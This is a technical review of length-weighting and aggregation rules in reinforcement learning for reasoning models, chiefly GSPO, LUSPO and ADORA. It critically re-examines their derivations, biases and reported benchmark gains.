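Balanced Aggregation had the best final score in three of the four settings and the best peak score in two. Its clearest loss was in peak score for the 7B model on Polaris, where token averaging beat it by 1.2 points. Measured by how often at least one of eight attempts was right, its final score for Qwen3-1.7B on Polaris was below those of both older rules, at 55.5% compared with 57.3% for sequence averaging.

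Averaged over the four settings, its final score was 0.9 points above sequence averaging and 1.8 above token averaging, but its peak score matched token averaging's. The benefit, if it is real, is mostly that the model deteriorates less late in training, so a developer who keeps the best checkpoint would gain little. The results lack a measure of spread across repeated runs, and most of the differences are small enough that a second run could reverse them.

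According to Huang and colleagues, the choice between the older rules depends on two properties of the responses. Sequence averaging does most harm when lengths vary widely, because it then gives very different weights to tokens in different responses. Token averaging does most harm when wrong answers are much longer than correct ones. Token averaging should suit Qwen2.5-Math-7B better, because its response lengths varied more and the length gap between its wrong and correct answers was generally smaller. Qwen3-1.7B had less variation and a larger gap, which should favour sequence averaging.

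The scores match this prediction in six of the eight comparisons. The exceptions are on DAPO-17k, where the 7B model ended higher with sequence averaging, and on Polaris, where the 1.7B model peaked slightly higher with token averaging. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two models that also differ in size, earlier training and response limit.

Under token averaging, the 7B model's training loss drifted well above zero, whereas it stayed close to zero under the other rules. Huang and colleagues take this as confirmation of the bias, but a positive loss shows only that the wrong answers were longer and doesn't establish whether that did any damage. Before the model has moved away from the one that produced the samples, the loss is the total weight of the wrong answers minus that of the right ones, which would be +0.087 in the example group.

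### GSPO, and multiplying by length

Length can also enter through the probability ratio. GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole response, defines it as

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|},$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$ is the probability of the response under the current model and $\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)$ its probability under the model that produced it. Its designers wanted a steadier ratio for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and whose token-by-token ratios are very noisy. GSPO's objective does not average over tokens explicitly. But the exponent brings the factor $1/|o_i|$ into the gradient, so GSPO has the same preference for short correct answers and long wrong ones as GRPO.

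Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the shrinking answers under GSPO to clipping, which in GSPO drops whole responses instead of single tokens. In their runs, clipping stopped the reinforcement of a correct response once its ratio rose above 1.0025, and stopped the penalty on a wrong one once its ratio fell below 0.998. The limit for wrong responses is closer to 1, so clipping drops more of them, and the preference for short correct answers dominates. Shorter answers leave the model less room for problems that need long working.

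Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO) corrects for length bias by multiplying each response's term in the objective by the response's length. This cancels the $1/|o_i|$ in the gradient and leaves the clipping unchanged. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the average on four mathematics tests rose from 37.3% under GSPO to 41.3% under LUSPO. With the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the score rose from 76.7% to 83.6% on AIME 2024 and from 59.2% to 76.3% on AIME 2025. Responses also became longer, from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for the smaller model and from 6,757 to 11,014 for the larger one.

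The 17-point gain on AIME 2025 is large, but these text experiments compare LUSPO only with GSPO. They don't show whether LUSPO is better than token averaging, which also gives all the tokens in a group equal weight. The comparison with GRPO used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for images and text. LUSPO averaged 45.6% on six tests, compared with 44.0% for GRPO and 43.6% for GSPO. It scored below GRPO on two of them. On one of these, DynaMath, it also scored below GSPO (24.6% against 25.9%), although the paper's table lists the difference as a gain.

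LUSPO's advantage can't come entirely from preventing the collapse in length. With the training data that included competition mathematics, GSPO's responses did not collapse, but LUSPO still averaged 45.9% to GSPO's 43.6%.

*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) also found that GSPO struggled to lengthen responses, especially with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but its results suggest caution about removing the division by length. With RLOO, which does not divide by length, responses grew usefully at first but then became enormous, and much of the added text was filler. LUSPO's reward included a penalty of up to 0.3 for responses close to the length limit, which may have helped to prevent this.

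Multiplying by length also leaves the ratio dependent on length, a problem that *ReSPO* (2026) analyses. If every token becomes 0.1% more probable, a 100-token response becomes 1.1 times as probable and a 1,000-token response 2.7 times. GSPO's ratio is 1.001 for both, so the longer the response, the more GSPO under-corrects for the difference between the current model and the one that produced the samples.

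### Why no rule is neutral in every sense

Under both Dr. GRPO and LUSPO, a response's total weight grows with its length, although both methods are called "unbiased". Dividing by length instead favours the tokens of short responses. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this trade-off the length bias dilemma in *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning*.

In July 2026, six of the same researchers published a more formal treatment, *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*. Outcome rewards, such as those in RLVR, depend only on the result. According to Schwab's *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026), the July paper examines whether a correct gradient is compatible with length neutrality for different classes of model, under explicit realizability assumptions about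 what the model's parameters can represent.

A rule is unbiased, in the sense used for Dr. GRPO, if its average update points along the gradient of the expected reward. The natural meaning of length-invariant is that a response's total weight does not depend on its length. Schwab's equations are enough to show why these two properties conflict. Let $w$ be the weight on each token of a response, $r$ its reward and $p$ the success rate. Let $S$ be the direction in which the parameters must move to make that response more probable. For one question, the average update is

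$$\mathbb{E}[w(r-p)S] = c\,\nabla p + p(1-p)(C_+ - C_-),$$

where $\nabla p$ is the gradient of the success rate and $c$ is a positive number. $C_+$ is the covariance between $w$ and $S$ among correct responses, and $C_-$ is the same among wrong ones.

If all correct responses have the same $w$, and all wrong responses have the same $w$, both covariances are zero and the update points exactly along $\nabla p$. The converse requires assuming that the model can change the probability of each response independently. Under that assumption, any difference in $w$ between two correct responses adds a push from one towards the other that is not in $\nabla p$.

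An unbiased rule must therefore give equal weight to every token in the 300-token and 900-token correct answers, which gives the longer answer three times the total weight, while a length-invariant rule must give both answers the same total. No rule can be both unbiased and length-invariant when correct answers to the same question differ in length. A real model shares its parameters across all responses and can't adjust each one separately, so the conflict might not arise in some cases, but a designer has no reason to expect that.

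By the same equation, giving correct and wrong responses different weights changes $c$ but not the average direction for that question. This applies to the 20% imbalance that Balanced Aggregation removes, so the longer wrong answers don't bias token averaging in this sense. Balanced Aggregation isn't biased either, apart from the variation in mean lengths between sampled groups. If Balanced Aggregation does train better models, the reason must be something else, perhaps less noisy updates or a different balance between questions.

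A biased update can still improve the model, but Schwab constructs a case in which dividing by length lowers the success rate. The model has three possible responses, which are a wrong one of 100 steps, a correct one of 100 steps and a correct one of a single step. The update favours the one-step answer so strongly that the long correct answer loses probability, some of which goes to the wrong answer. This needs extreme differences in length. Schwab checked 1,176 combinations of starting probabilities, and the update never lowered the success rate when the long responses were up to ten times the length of the short one. At a hundred times the length, it did so in 13% of the combinations.

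Schwab also simulated training in a small artificial system built to produce this effect. Dividing by length lowered the average reward at first, but the final average was 0.971, compared with 0.955 without the division. Although biased, division by length ended with a higher reward at all three learning rates tested. Designers who want a neutral rule therefore have to decide which kind of neutrality matters, and a rule with the correct gradient can still produce a worse model.

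Ding and colleagues try to avoid the choice by comparing texts of equal length. Their method, EqLen, generates two responses in parallel. When one ends, EqLen compares it with the other response up to the same point. The unfinished response then becomes the shared beginning of two new continuations, and the process repeats. On the 2025 AIME, EqLen scored 5.4 points above the best competing method.

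That gain may not come from the equal lengths, because EqLen also changes the rewards. An unfinished text gets the best reward that any of its continuations earns. If it has two independent continuations, each with a 50% chance of being right, it earns the reward 75% of the time, while a finished response with the same chance earns it 50% of the time. The comparison could therefore favour unfinished texts, even though both texts are the same length.

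## ADORA's rule for weighting questions by length and difficulty

ADORA (Advantage Dynamics via Online Rollout Adaptation) deliberately uses response length to decide which questions should count for more, whereas the averaging rules weight responses by length as a side effect. Gui and Ren (2025) introduced it in a March blog post. They objected that existing methods weighted all training questions equally, even though some matter most while the model is learning a skill and others mainly serve as checks once it has the skill.

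Their remedy is one line of code that runs after GRPO has computed the advantages and multiplies them by a weight calculated from each question's responses and their rewards. The post lets users choose the weighting function and apply it for only part of training. *ADORA* (Ren, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) sets out specific functions for text models and for vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

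GRPO samples new responses each time a question comes up, so its advantages already change with the success rate, and the paper's description of them as static is misleading. But GRPO's built-in difficulty weight is the same whether one or seven of eight responses are correct, and GRPO can't favour a question based on the length of its correct answers. ADORA adds a preference based on success rate and another based on the length of correct answers.

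### The two tests and the weights

A question has a "length advantage" if its longest correct response is longer than the average of its wrong responses:

$$L^{+}_{\max} > \bar L^{-}.$$

It has a "difficulty advantage" if the model sometimes solves it, but in no more than a set share of attempts:

$$0 < p \le \tau, \qquad \tau = 0.5.$$

Ren and colleagues sample eight responses per question, so between one and four of them must be correct.

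Vision-language models use only the length test, and text models use both:

$$w_{\text{vision}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the length test passes}\\ 0.1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad w_{\text{text}} = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if both tests pass}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

ADORA multiplies the advantages of all eight responses to a question by the same weight. It repeats its tests each time it samples a question, so Ren and colleagues call the questions that pass "temporarily advantageous samples". A text question loses its extra weight once the model solves it more than half the time.

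The paper calls the vision rule attenuation and the text rule amplification, but under AdamW only the ratio between the weights matters much. The KL penalty changes this little because its coefficient is only 0.001. The ratio is 10 to 1 under the vision rule and 2 to 1 under the text rule. If half the questions in a batch pass and all are otherwise alike, the passing questions carry 91% of the total weight under the vision rule and 67% under the text rule.

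### What the rule does to the example group

In the example group, the longest correct response has 900 tokens, the wrong ones average 650 and the success rate is 0.375, so the question passes both tests. Now suppose that the 900-token response had reached the same correct answer in 640 tokens. The length test would fail by ten tokens:

| Longest correct response | Text weight | Advantages (correct / wrong) | Vision weight | Advantages (correct / wrong) |
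|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 tokens | 2 | +2.582 / −1.549 | 1 | +1.291 / −0.775 |
| 640 tokens | 1 | +1.291 / −0.775 | 0.1 | +0.129 / −0.077 |

Under the text rule, the 900-token response doubles the advantages of the whole group, including those of the 300- and 420-token correct answers. Ren and colleagues criticise GRPO for treating all successful responses equally, however informative they are, but ADORA also treats successful responses to the same question equally.

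Shortening the 900-token answer cuts the whole question's vision weight by a factor of ten, even though no response has become more or less correct. Lengthening a wrong answer can have the same effect. Ren and colleagues cap responses at 4,096 tokens. If the 800-token wrong answer had run to that limit, the average wrong length would have been 1,309 tokens, and the 900-token correct answer would no longer have passed.

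The group also shows that a question can pass the length test even when training on it favors shorter responses. Its correct answers average 540 tokens, 110 fewer than its wrong ones, so reinforcing them over the wrong ones tends to shorten future responses if every token counts equally. The text rule doubles that effect because it considers only the longest correct answer.

### Why long successes might teach more

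Ren and colleagues argue that short correct responses often exploit shortcuts. An answer reached by guessing, or by recognising a familiar pattern in the question, earns the same reward as a worked solution. If such responses dominate early training, the model may learn shallow habits. They think longer correct responses are more likely to contain deliberation, including the checking and backtracking that researchers hope to encourage.

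*FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of correct responses from a range of models. These responses were most common early in training and became much rarer later. When the researchers used another model to detect them and penalised them as if they were wrong, the trained model ended up better but improved more slowly at first. *FAPO* concludes that correct responses with flawed reasoning help the model learn early on but hold it back later. That complicates ADORA's case for suppressing shortcuts in weak models from the start.

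*Visionary-R1* (2025) reports that vision-language models trained with GRPO often took a shortcut, ignoring the image and answering simple questions from patterns in the text. It has the model describe the image before reasoning about it, and rewards the description. This addresses the problem directly, whereas a long answer that never uses the image can still pass ADORA's length test.

Response length is a doubtful guide to whether a correct answer was reached by valid reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) studies solutions that jump to the right answer without a valid argument. It reports a correlation of −0.24 between a response's length and whether it was verified as correct, so longer responses were somewhat less likely to pass. Question difficulty may explain part of this correlation, but the result does not support treating length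 as a sign of careful work.

#### Evidence from fine-tuning on long answers

Better evidence for ADORA's argument comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model. In *Select2Reason*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ranked 196,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 by length and trained models on the longest, middle and shortest. Training on the longest consistently gave the best results, while training on the shortest sometimes made the model worse. On AIME 2024, a model trained on the longest tenth solved 42.5% of problems, and one trained on a random tenth solved 33.1%. The long solutions also contained more words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which Yang and colleagues take as signs of rethinking.

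However, the long and short solutions answered different questions. One of the short examples just adds 6, 4 and 30, which would probably teach a model little about competition mathematics even if the solution were longer. The longest tenth also contains more text than a random tenth, so the model had more to learn from. *NaturalThoughts* (2025), which compares ways of selecting reasoning data, also found that selecting by length was hard to beat. But its best methods chose solutions with quite different ranges of length, so length can't be the only cause of better results.

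Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tested more directly whether checking helps. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point where a response reached a candidate answer. In more than 90% of cases, the reasoning between one candidate answer and the next left the answer unchanged. For most models, it turned a wrong answer into a right one less than 2% of the time. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

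Yet long correct solutions were better to train on. Kang and colleagues took correct solutions that reached the right answer more than six times and made six versions of each, ending at its first through sixth candidate answers. They grouped the versions into six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Models trained on the longest versions were 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on the shortest, even though the longest set contained only half as many questions. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from getting the first answer right more often and only 0.3 from later corrections.

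This is the strongest support for ADORA's premise, because all the solutions were correct, came from the same pool of questions and used the same training budget. Kang and colleagues suggest that the long correct solutions exposed the models to several routes through the same problem. Teaching the models to catch mistakes, which is the explanation Ren and colleagues give, was not the main effect.

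He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a less favourable result for length in *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*. They used an editing model to cut long, correct solutions to 4,780 questions at the point where the answer was adequately supported. Models fine-tuned on the shortened solutions did better than models fine-tuned on the originals. The correct answer became more predictable to an evaluating model as it read the parts that were kept, then less predictable as it read the deleted endings. He, Wu and colleagues do not conclude that every long ending is harmful.

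The two studies cut their solutions at different points, so both results could hold. A second derivation may be worth imitating, but aimless reasoning after the answer is settled is not. Neither response length nor ADORA can distinguish between the two.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, a long solution by DeepSeek-R1 can show a smaller model methods it would never have found. In GRPO, every response comes from the model itself, so training on a long success can only make the model do more often something it already does. None of these experiments tested ADORA's assumption that a question with one long success is worth more training than a question without one.

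### Why weak and strong reasoners get different rules

Ren and colleagues treat vision-language models as weak reasoners. Early in training, these models' rewarded responses often contain little reasoning, so the priority is to keep those responses from setting the direction of training. The rule for these models reduces the weight of any question that has no long successful response, and it ignores difficulty. Adding the difficulty test brought no significant further gain.

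According to the ADORA paper, text models start with stronger reasoning, and their responses naturally get longer during training. They then risk plateauing as they keep practising what they can already do. The rule for text models never lowers a question's weight below its ordinary level, and it doubles the weight of questions that are both difficult and solved at length. Length alone would not be a sufficient test, because a model can write a long solution to an easy question.

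The distinction is reasonable, but the paper sorts models by whether they take images, not by measured reasoning ability. It therefore applies the rule for strong reasoners to Mistral-7B, a text model that solved only 5.4% of MATH500 problems before training. Someone training a weak text model would have reason to try the vision rule, but the paper gives no threshold for choosing between the two.

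Pushing weak models towards longer responses also carries a risk. *Through the Valley* (2025) fine-tuned small Qwen models on long worked solutions and found that 8,000 examples were enough for them to adopt the outward signs of reflection. In the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, responses with these signs were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without. A weak model can evidently pick up the style of careful reasoning quickly, and a response padded in that style would help its question pass the length test. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting of questions may also become unreliable if the starting model reasons badly.

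### Whether the weighted gradient is unbiased

Ren and colleagues state that multiplying by the weight "preserves the unbiased nature of the policy gradient", because the weight is set per question, not per token. GRPO's division by the standard deviation already biases the gradient. However, *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that, with large groups, this division only changes which function of the success rate training maximises, and that the same is true of any weight that depends only on the success rate. ADORA's difficulty test on its own would be such a weight. It would make any gain below a success rate of 50% count twice as much as it does under GRPO.

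The length test does not fit, because it depends on which responses the model happens to produce. A small calculation, not in the ADORA paper, shows the consequence. In a group of two responses, one correct and one wrong, the standard deviation is always 0.5 and the advantages are always +1 and −1. With groups of two, if the loss does not divide by response length, plain GRPO's average update exactly equals the gradient of the success rate, so any bias must come from the length test.

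Let $\lambda$ be the lower weight, 0.1 in the vision rule. A correct response of length $\ell$ passes the test if the wrong response is shorter, and a wrong response of length $m$ leaves the test passed if the correct one is longer. Their expected weights are

$$a(\ell) = \lambda + (1-\lambda)\Pr(L^- < \ell), \qquad b(m) = \lambda + (1-\lambda)\Pr(L^+ > m),$$

where $L^-$ and $L^+$ are the lengths of the wrong and correct responses. The expected weight of a correct response rises with its length, and the expected weight of a wrong response falls.

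Suppose that the model has four correct answers, of 200, 500, 600 and 900 tokens, and four wrong ones, of 300, 400, 700 and 800 tokens, all equally likely. Both kinds average 550 tokens. The expected weights are:

| Response | Expected vision weight | Expected text weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Correct, 500 or 600 tokens | 0.55 | 1.50 |
| Correct, 900 tokens | 1.00 | 2.00 |
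| Wrong, 300 or 400 tokens | 0.78 | 1.75 |
| Wrong, 700 or 800 tokens | 0.33 | 1.25 |

Under the vision rule, training reinforces the 900-token success ten times as strongly, on average, as the 200-token success. It also penalises the short failures more than twice as strongly as the long ones, and both effects lengthen responses. If the model could adjust the probability of each answer separately, the first update would leave the average length at 550 tokens under plain GRPO but raise it under ADORA.

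Schwab's equation for weights that vary with length also applies here, with $a$ as the weight of a correct response and $b$ as the weight of a wrong one. Its first term points along the gradient of the success rate. This term is harmless and acts as a question weight of the kind the paper describes. The covariances in the equation are zero only if the expected weights do not vary with the response in a way that affects the gradient, and the length test makes them vary.

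ADORA multiplies all the advantages within a group by the same number. But across many groups, long correct responses appear more often in groups with a high weight, so on average ADORA favors them in the way that weighting individual responses would. The same is true of larger groups, because lengthening a correct response can turn a failed test into a pass but never the reverse, while lengthening a wrong one can only turn a pass into a fail. The effect is weaker in groups of eight, where a single response is less likely to decide the result.

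The objective that Ren and colleagues print also divides by response length, which favours short correct answers. In the example, this division alone would reinforce each token of the 900-token correct answer less than a quarter as strongly as each token of the 200-token one. With the vision weights, each token of the longer answer gets more than twice as much reinforcement as each token of the shorter one. With the text weights, it still gets less than half as much, so the length test reduces the preference for short correct answers without reversing it. For wrong answers, the division and the length test both weaken the penalty on long ones.

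The bias may be welcome, since Ren and colleagues want longer reasoning, and ADORA's models do write longer answers than GRPO's. But it means the method encourages length directly, not only by choosing better questions. A designer could avoid this by calculating the weight from responses sampled on an earlier pass through the data. The weight would then be independent of the responses it multiplies, but slightly out of date.

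### How the number of successes affects the length test

The length test compares the longest correct response with the average length of the wrong ones, so a question with more correct responses has more chances to pass. Suppose that length is unrelated to correctness, so that correct and wrong responses have the same symmetric distribution of lengths, and treat the average wrong length as fixed at the centre of that distribution. Each correct response then has a 50% chance of exceeding the average, so a question with $k$ correct responses passes with probability $1 - 2^{-k}$, which is 50% for one correct response and 87.5% for three.

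In practice the average wrong length varies from group to group, which lowers the figure somewhat when there are several successes. The table gives both versions for groups of eight, with normally distributed lengths in the version that lets the average vary, and the average weights that follow from it. (Ren and colleagues do not report such a calculation.)

| Correct out of 8 | Passes, fixed average | Passes, varying average | Average vision weight | Average text weight |
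|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.55 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 75% | 73% | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 84% | 0.85 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 94% | 89% | 0.90 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 97% | 91% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 98% | 91% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 99% | 88% | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Even when length carries no information, the length test favours questions with more successes. Under the vision rule, a question with one success in eight gets an average weight of 0.55, and a question with seven gets 0.89. Plain GRPO gives the two questions the same total weight, but the vision rule gives the hard one only 62% as much as the easy one and has no difficulty test to compensate.

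ADORA's text rule does give hard questions a bonus, but its length test works against it. Plain GRPO's own difficulty weight gives a question with one success 66% of the weight of a question with equal numbers of successes and failures. Adding ADORA's text weights lowers that figure to 53%. The hardest questions the model can solve gain weight relative to easy ones but lose weight relative to those of medium difficulty. Their total weight is about the same as that of questions with five successes, which get no bonus. The total falls by almost half between four successes and five.

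Real response lengths are unlikely to be symmetric, because a few very long responses usually pull the average above the typical length. This makes a single success less likely to pass the test. For an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed in this way, the fixed-average figures would be 37% for one success and 75% for three.

Wrong answers also tend to be longer than correct ones. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten responses to each of 150 problems from two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. On problems with both right and wrong responses, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger. Gaps that large can't occur under ADORA's limit of 4,096 tokens, but smaller gaps still affect how often questions pass. If wrong answers are longer by one standard deviation, a question with one success passes only 16% of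 the time, and a question with three successes 40%.

If the rule compared the average lengths of correct and wrong answers, having more successes would no longer make a question more likely to pass. A question would pass half the time, whether it had one success or seven, if lengths were symmetrically distributed and unrelated to correctness. The example group would fail this test because its correct answers are shorter on average than its wrong ones.

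## What the ADORA experiments found

The length test is crude, but weighting by it can still improve training. The first evidence for ADORA came in a March 2025 post by Gui and Ren, who added it to Logic-RL, an existing recipe for training a model on logic puzzles, and tested the trained model on competition mathematics. After 100 training steps, the model scored 40 on AMC problems, while the Logic-RL paper had reported 39 after 1,200 steps. It scored 7 on AIME problems, which they call comparable to Logic-RL's score.

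This comparison can't establish a twelvefold speed-up, because the original run may have come close to 39 long before it stopped. The relevant comparison is with plain Logic-RL's score after 100 steps.

In the 2026 paper, which has a better design, Ren and colleagues trained each model with plain GRPO and again with ADORA's weights added, using the same learning rate, eight responses per question and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. They trained three vision-language models on about 2,000 questions from Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and four text models on 12,000 problems from MATH. All seven models are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

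### Text models

The paper averages accuracy over six tests. The last column of the table below averages the gains on four of them (GSM8K, MATH500, CollegeMath and OlympiadBench). It leaves out AMC23 and AIME24 because they have only 40 and 30 problems.

| | GRPO, six tests | ADORA, six tests | Gain, six tests | Gain, four larger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.2% | 51.7% | +3.5 | +1.3 |
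| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 25.8% | +2.1 | +3.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 28.8% | 30.5% | +1.7 | +1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.7% | 18.6% | +0.8 | +1.3 |

Qwen2.5-7B has the largest mean gain of the four text models because of AMC23, where its score rose from 50% to 62.5%. It solved five more problems on that test, which account for 2.1 points of its 3.5-point mean gain. Without AMC23, the mean gain is 1.7 points, 40% of which comes from one additional AIME24 problem. On the four larger tests, Qwen2.5-7B gained no more than DeepSeek-Math or Mistral did.

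Five problems out of 40 could easily be luck. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that accuracy varied by up to 13% on AMC23 and 15% on AIME24. Ren and colleagues avoid this source of noise by testing at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. But a model from a slightly different training run would still solve a slightly different set of problems.

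Repeated training runs would show how large that effect is. Ren and colleagues report averages over three separate runs. One AMC23 problem is worth 2.5 points, so if the runs had solved different numbers of problems, their average would usually fall between multiples of 2.5. Yet all eight AMC23 scores for the trained models are multiples of 2.5, and all eight AIME24 scores also correspond to whole numbers of problems. The most likely explanation is that the three runs were repeated tests of one trained model, which at temperature 0 give nearly the same answers each time. In that case, the averages don't show how much results vary between training runs.

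The most consistent evidence comes from MATH500, where scores rose for all four models, by 2.3 to 5.6 points. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so no single gain is conclusive, but gains in all four models are stronger evidence. The MATH500 problems come from the same collection as the training questions. On GSM8K, which contains school word problems, the changes ranged from −0.2 to +0.6 points. ADORA seems to have helped most on problems similar to the training questions.

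The training curves for the text task also favour ADORA. Its average reward reached 0.75 within 100 steps, while GRPO's had not reached that level after 250. Each step covers 256 questions with eight responses each, so average reward is much less noisy than the score on a 40-problem test. However, it measures performance on the training questions, which the ADORA model had seen about twice by step 100 and the GRPO model about five times by step 250. It is surprising that doubling the weight of some questions would speed up learning so much, so repeating the experiment with new seeds would be more useful than adding another benchmark.

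Ren and colleagues also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. ADORA matched or beat GRPO across the benchmarks. Both beat the untrained model when $k$ was small, but the untrained model sometimes overtook them at larger values. On AMC23, the ADORA model solved every problem within 64 attempts, while the GRPO and untrained models did not. Ren and colleagues conclude that ADORA widens the range of problems the model can solve. Some of these successes could be lucky guesses, since a 5% chance of guessing correctly on one attempt becomes a 96% chance over 64. Ren and colleagues inspected solutions by hand to rule this out, but their conclusion still rests largely on a few problems in a 40-problem test.

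### Vision-language models

The reported gains are larger for two of the three models that take images. Averaged over four scores, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 51.0% before training to 54.0% with GRPO and 58.4% with ADORA, so adding the weights improved the average more than GRPO alone did. InternVL3-2B rose from 35.3% with GRPO to 39.3% with ADORA, and Gemma3-4B from 24.2% to 25.3%. The four scores are not fully independent, because one covers all of MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, and another covers only the MathVerse questions posed entirely within the image.

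Despite these gains, ADORA's training reward was about the same as GRPO's or slightly lower. Ren and colleagues infer that the model trained with GRPO learned visual shortcuts that worked only on the training questions, while ADORA pushed the model towards real reasoning.

An outside test contradicts both the gain and the explanation. *NoisyRollout* (2025), which proposes adding random noise to some of the images used in training, compares many released models, including ADORA-7B. It also includes a plain GRPO run that started from the same base model and used Geometry3K:

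| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | Plain GRPO | ADORA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 67.5% | 70.5% | 71.1% |
| MathVerse | 46.2% | 50.8% | 50.1% |
| MathVision | 25.0% | 27.3% | 27.6% |
| WeMath | 63.1% | 67.4% | 67.1% |
| HallusionBench | 64.6% | 69.8% | 53.1% |

Plain GRPO and ADORA-7B both average 54.0% on the four mathematics tests. On HallusionBench, which measures whether a model perceives images correctly, ADORA-7B scored 16.7 points below GRPO and 11.5 below its base model. This score should have gone up if ADORA had trained the model to rely less on shortcuts and more on the image. The drop could partly reflect a mismatch between the model and the test's prompt format, since the base model scored 71.2% when told to answer directly and 64.6% when told to reason first.

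The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The GRPO run sampled twelve responses per question instead of eight and gave every token equal weight. The test also dates from April 2025, so its ADORA-7B must be an early release. It may differ from the model in the 2026 paper, although Gui and Ren's post and the paper both report a MathVista score of 73.5%.

Even so, Ren and colleagues seem to have compared ADORA with a weak baseline. Their scores for the untrained model are within 0.2 points of those in *NoisyRollout* on MathVista and MathVerse, so the two evaluations seem compatible. But their GRPO run scored 48.2% on MathVerse, while six GRPO runs in *NoisyRollout*, with different sampling temperatures, scored between 50.2% and 51.2%. More than half of ADORA's 4.7-point advantage on MathVerse may therefore come from a GRPO run that scored lower than it should have.

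Other published comparisons add little. *MM-Eureka* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2025) includes Adora-7B among the models it compares with its own. Adora-7B scores higher than its base model on four of six tests, the same on OlympiadBench and lower on MathVision (23.0% against 25.4%). The paper doesn't include a plain GRPO run on the same questions, so the comparison can't show what the weights contributed. It also uses official scores where they exist, and its MathVista score for Adora-7B is the same 73.5% reported earlier.

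Meng and colleagues report a MathVision score of 23.0% for Adora-7B, while *NoisyRollout* reports 27.6%, a difference as large as the gain ADORA is supposed to produce. The two papers' scores for the untrained model differ by only 0.4 points, so the prompt used for the trained model is a plausible cause.

*DIVA-GRPO* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 48.2% for Adora-7B and 46.2% for its base model, but these figures also come from Meng and colleagues. According to ModalMinds' *MM-EUREKA*, the project page for Meng and colleagues' model, the team added ADORA to its training code but trained the released 7B model with GRPO and a filter that removes questions with no signal. None of these sources reports an independent comparison of ADORA and GRPO under matched settings.

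### Changing the rule

Ren and colleagues varied each part of the rule to test whether the results depended on particular settings. For text models, they tried difficulty thresholds of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and 0.5 gave the best balance between GSM8K and AIME24. At a threshold of 1, every question with at least one success passes the difficulty test, so the rule depends on length alone. Multipliers above 1 and up to 3 all beat plain GRPO, with the best results between 1.5 and 2.5. For vision-language models, any reduced weight below 1 helped, and values from 0.05 to 0.2 worked best.

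The method works with a wide range of multipliers, which is reassuring because an effect that appeared only at exactly 2 would look like chance. The evidence for the threshold is weaker. GSM8K scores barely differ between methods and AIME24 has only 30 problems, so neither test is good for comparing thresholds. Both tests also appear in the main results, so if Ren and colleagues used them to choose 0.5, those results are slightly inflated.

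Vision-language models did best when passing questions counted 5 to 20 times as much as failing ones, while text models did best at 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. At 20 to 1, the rule nearly discards the failing questions, so it would be useful to compare it with a simple filter that removes them entirely.

Another ablation compares using the two tests separately and together. For text models, using both worked better than using either alone. Length alone helped more on moderately difficult benchmarks, and difficulty alone helped more on the hardest. This is the paper's best evidence that length adds something beyond difficulty. However, the comparison is confounded because fewer questions pass both tests than pass one, so the ablation changes how many questions get extra weight as well as which ones. A fair comparison would select the same number of questions with each rule.

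ADORA also improved on DAPO, raising overall accuracy from 57.5% to 59.9%. This makes it less likely that ADORA outperformed GRPO only by offsetting a bias in GRPO's sequence averaging, which favours short correct answers. ADORA's length test partly offsets that bias, but DAPO's token averaging doesn't have it, so the same explanation wouldn't account for the gain over DAPO. The evidence is limited to one comparison without a measure of spread, so it can't rule the explanation out.

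More data did not remove the gap between ADORA and GRPO for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| | 2,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.0% | 55.3% |
| ADORA | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Gap | 4.4 | 4.1 |

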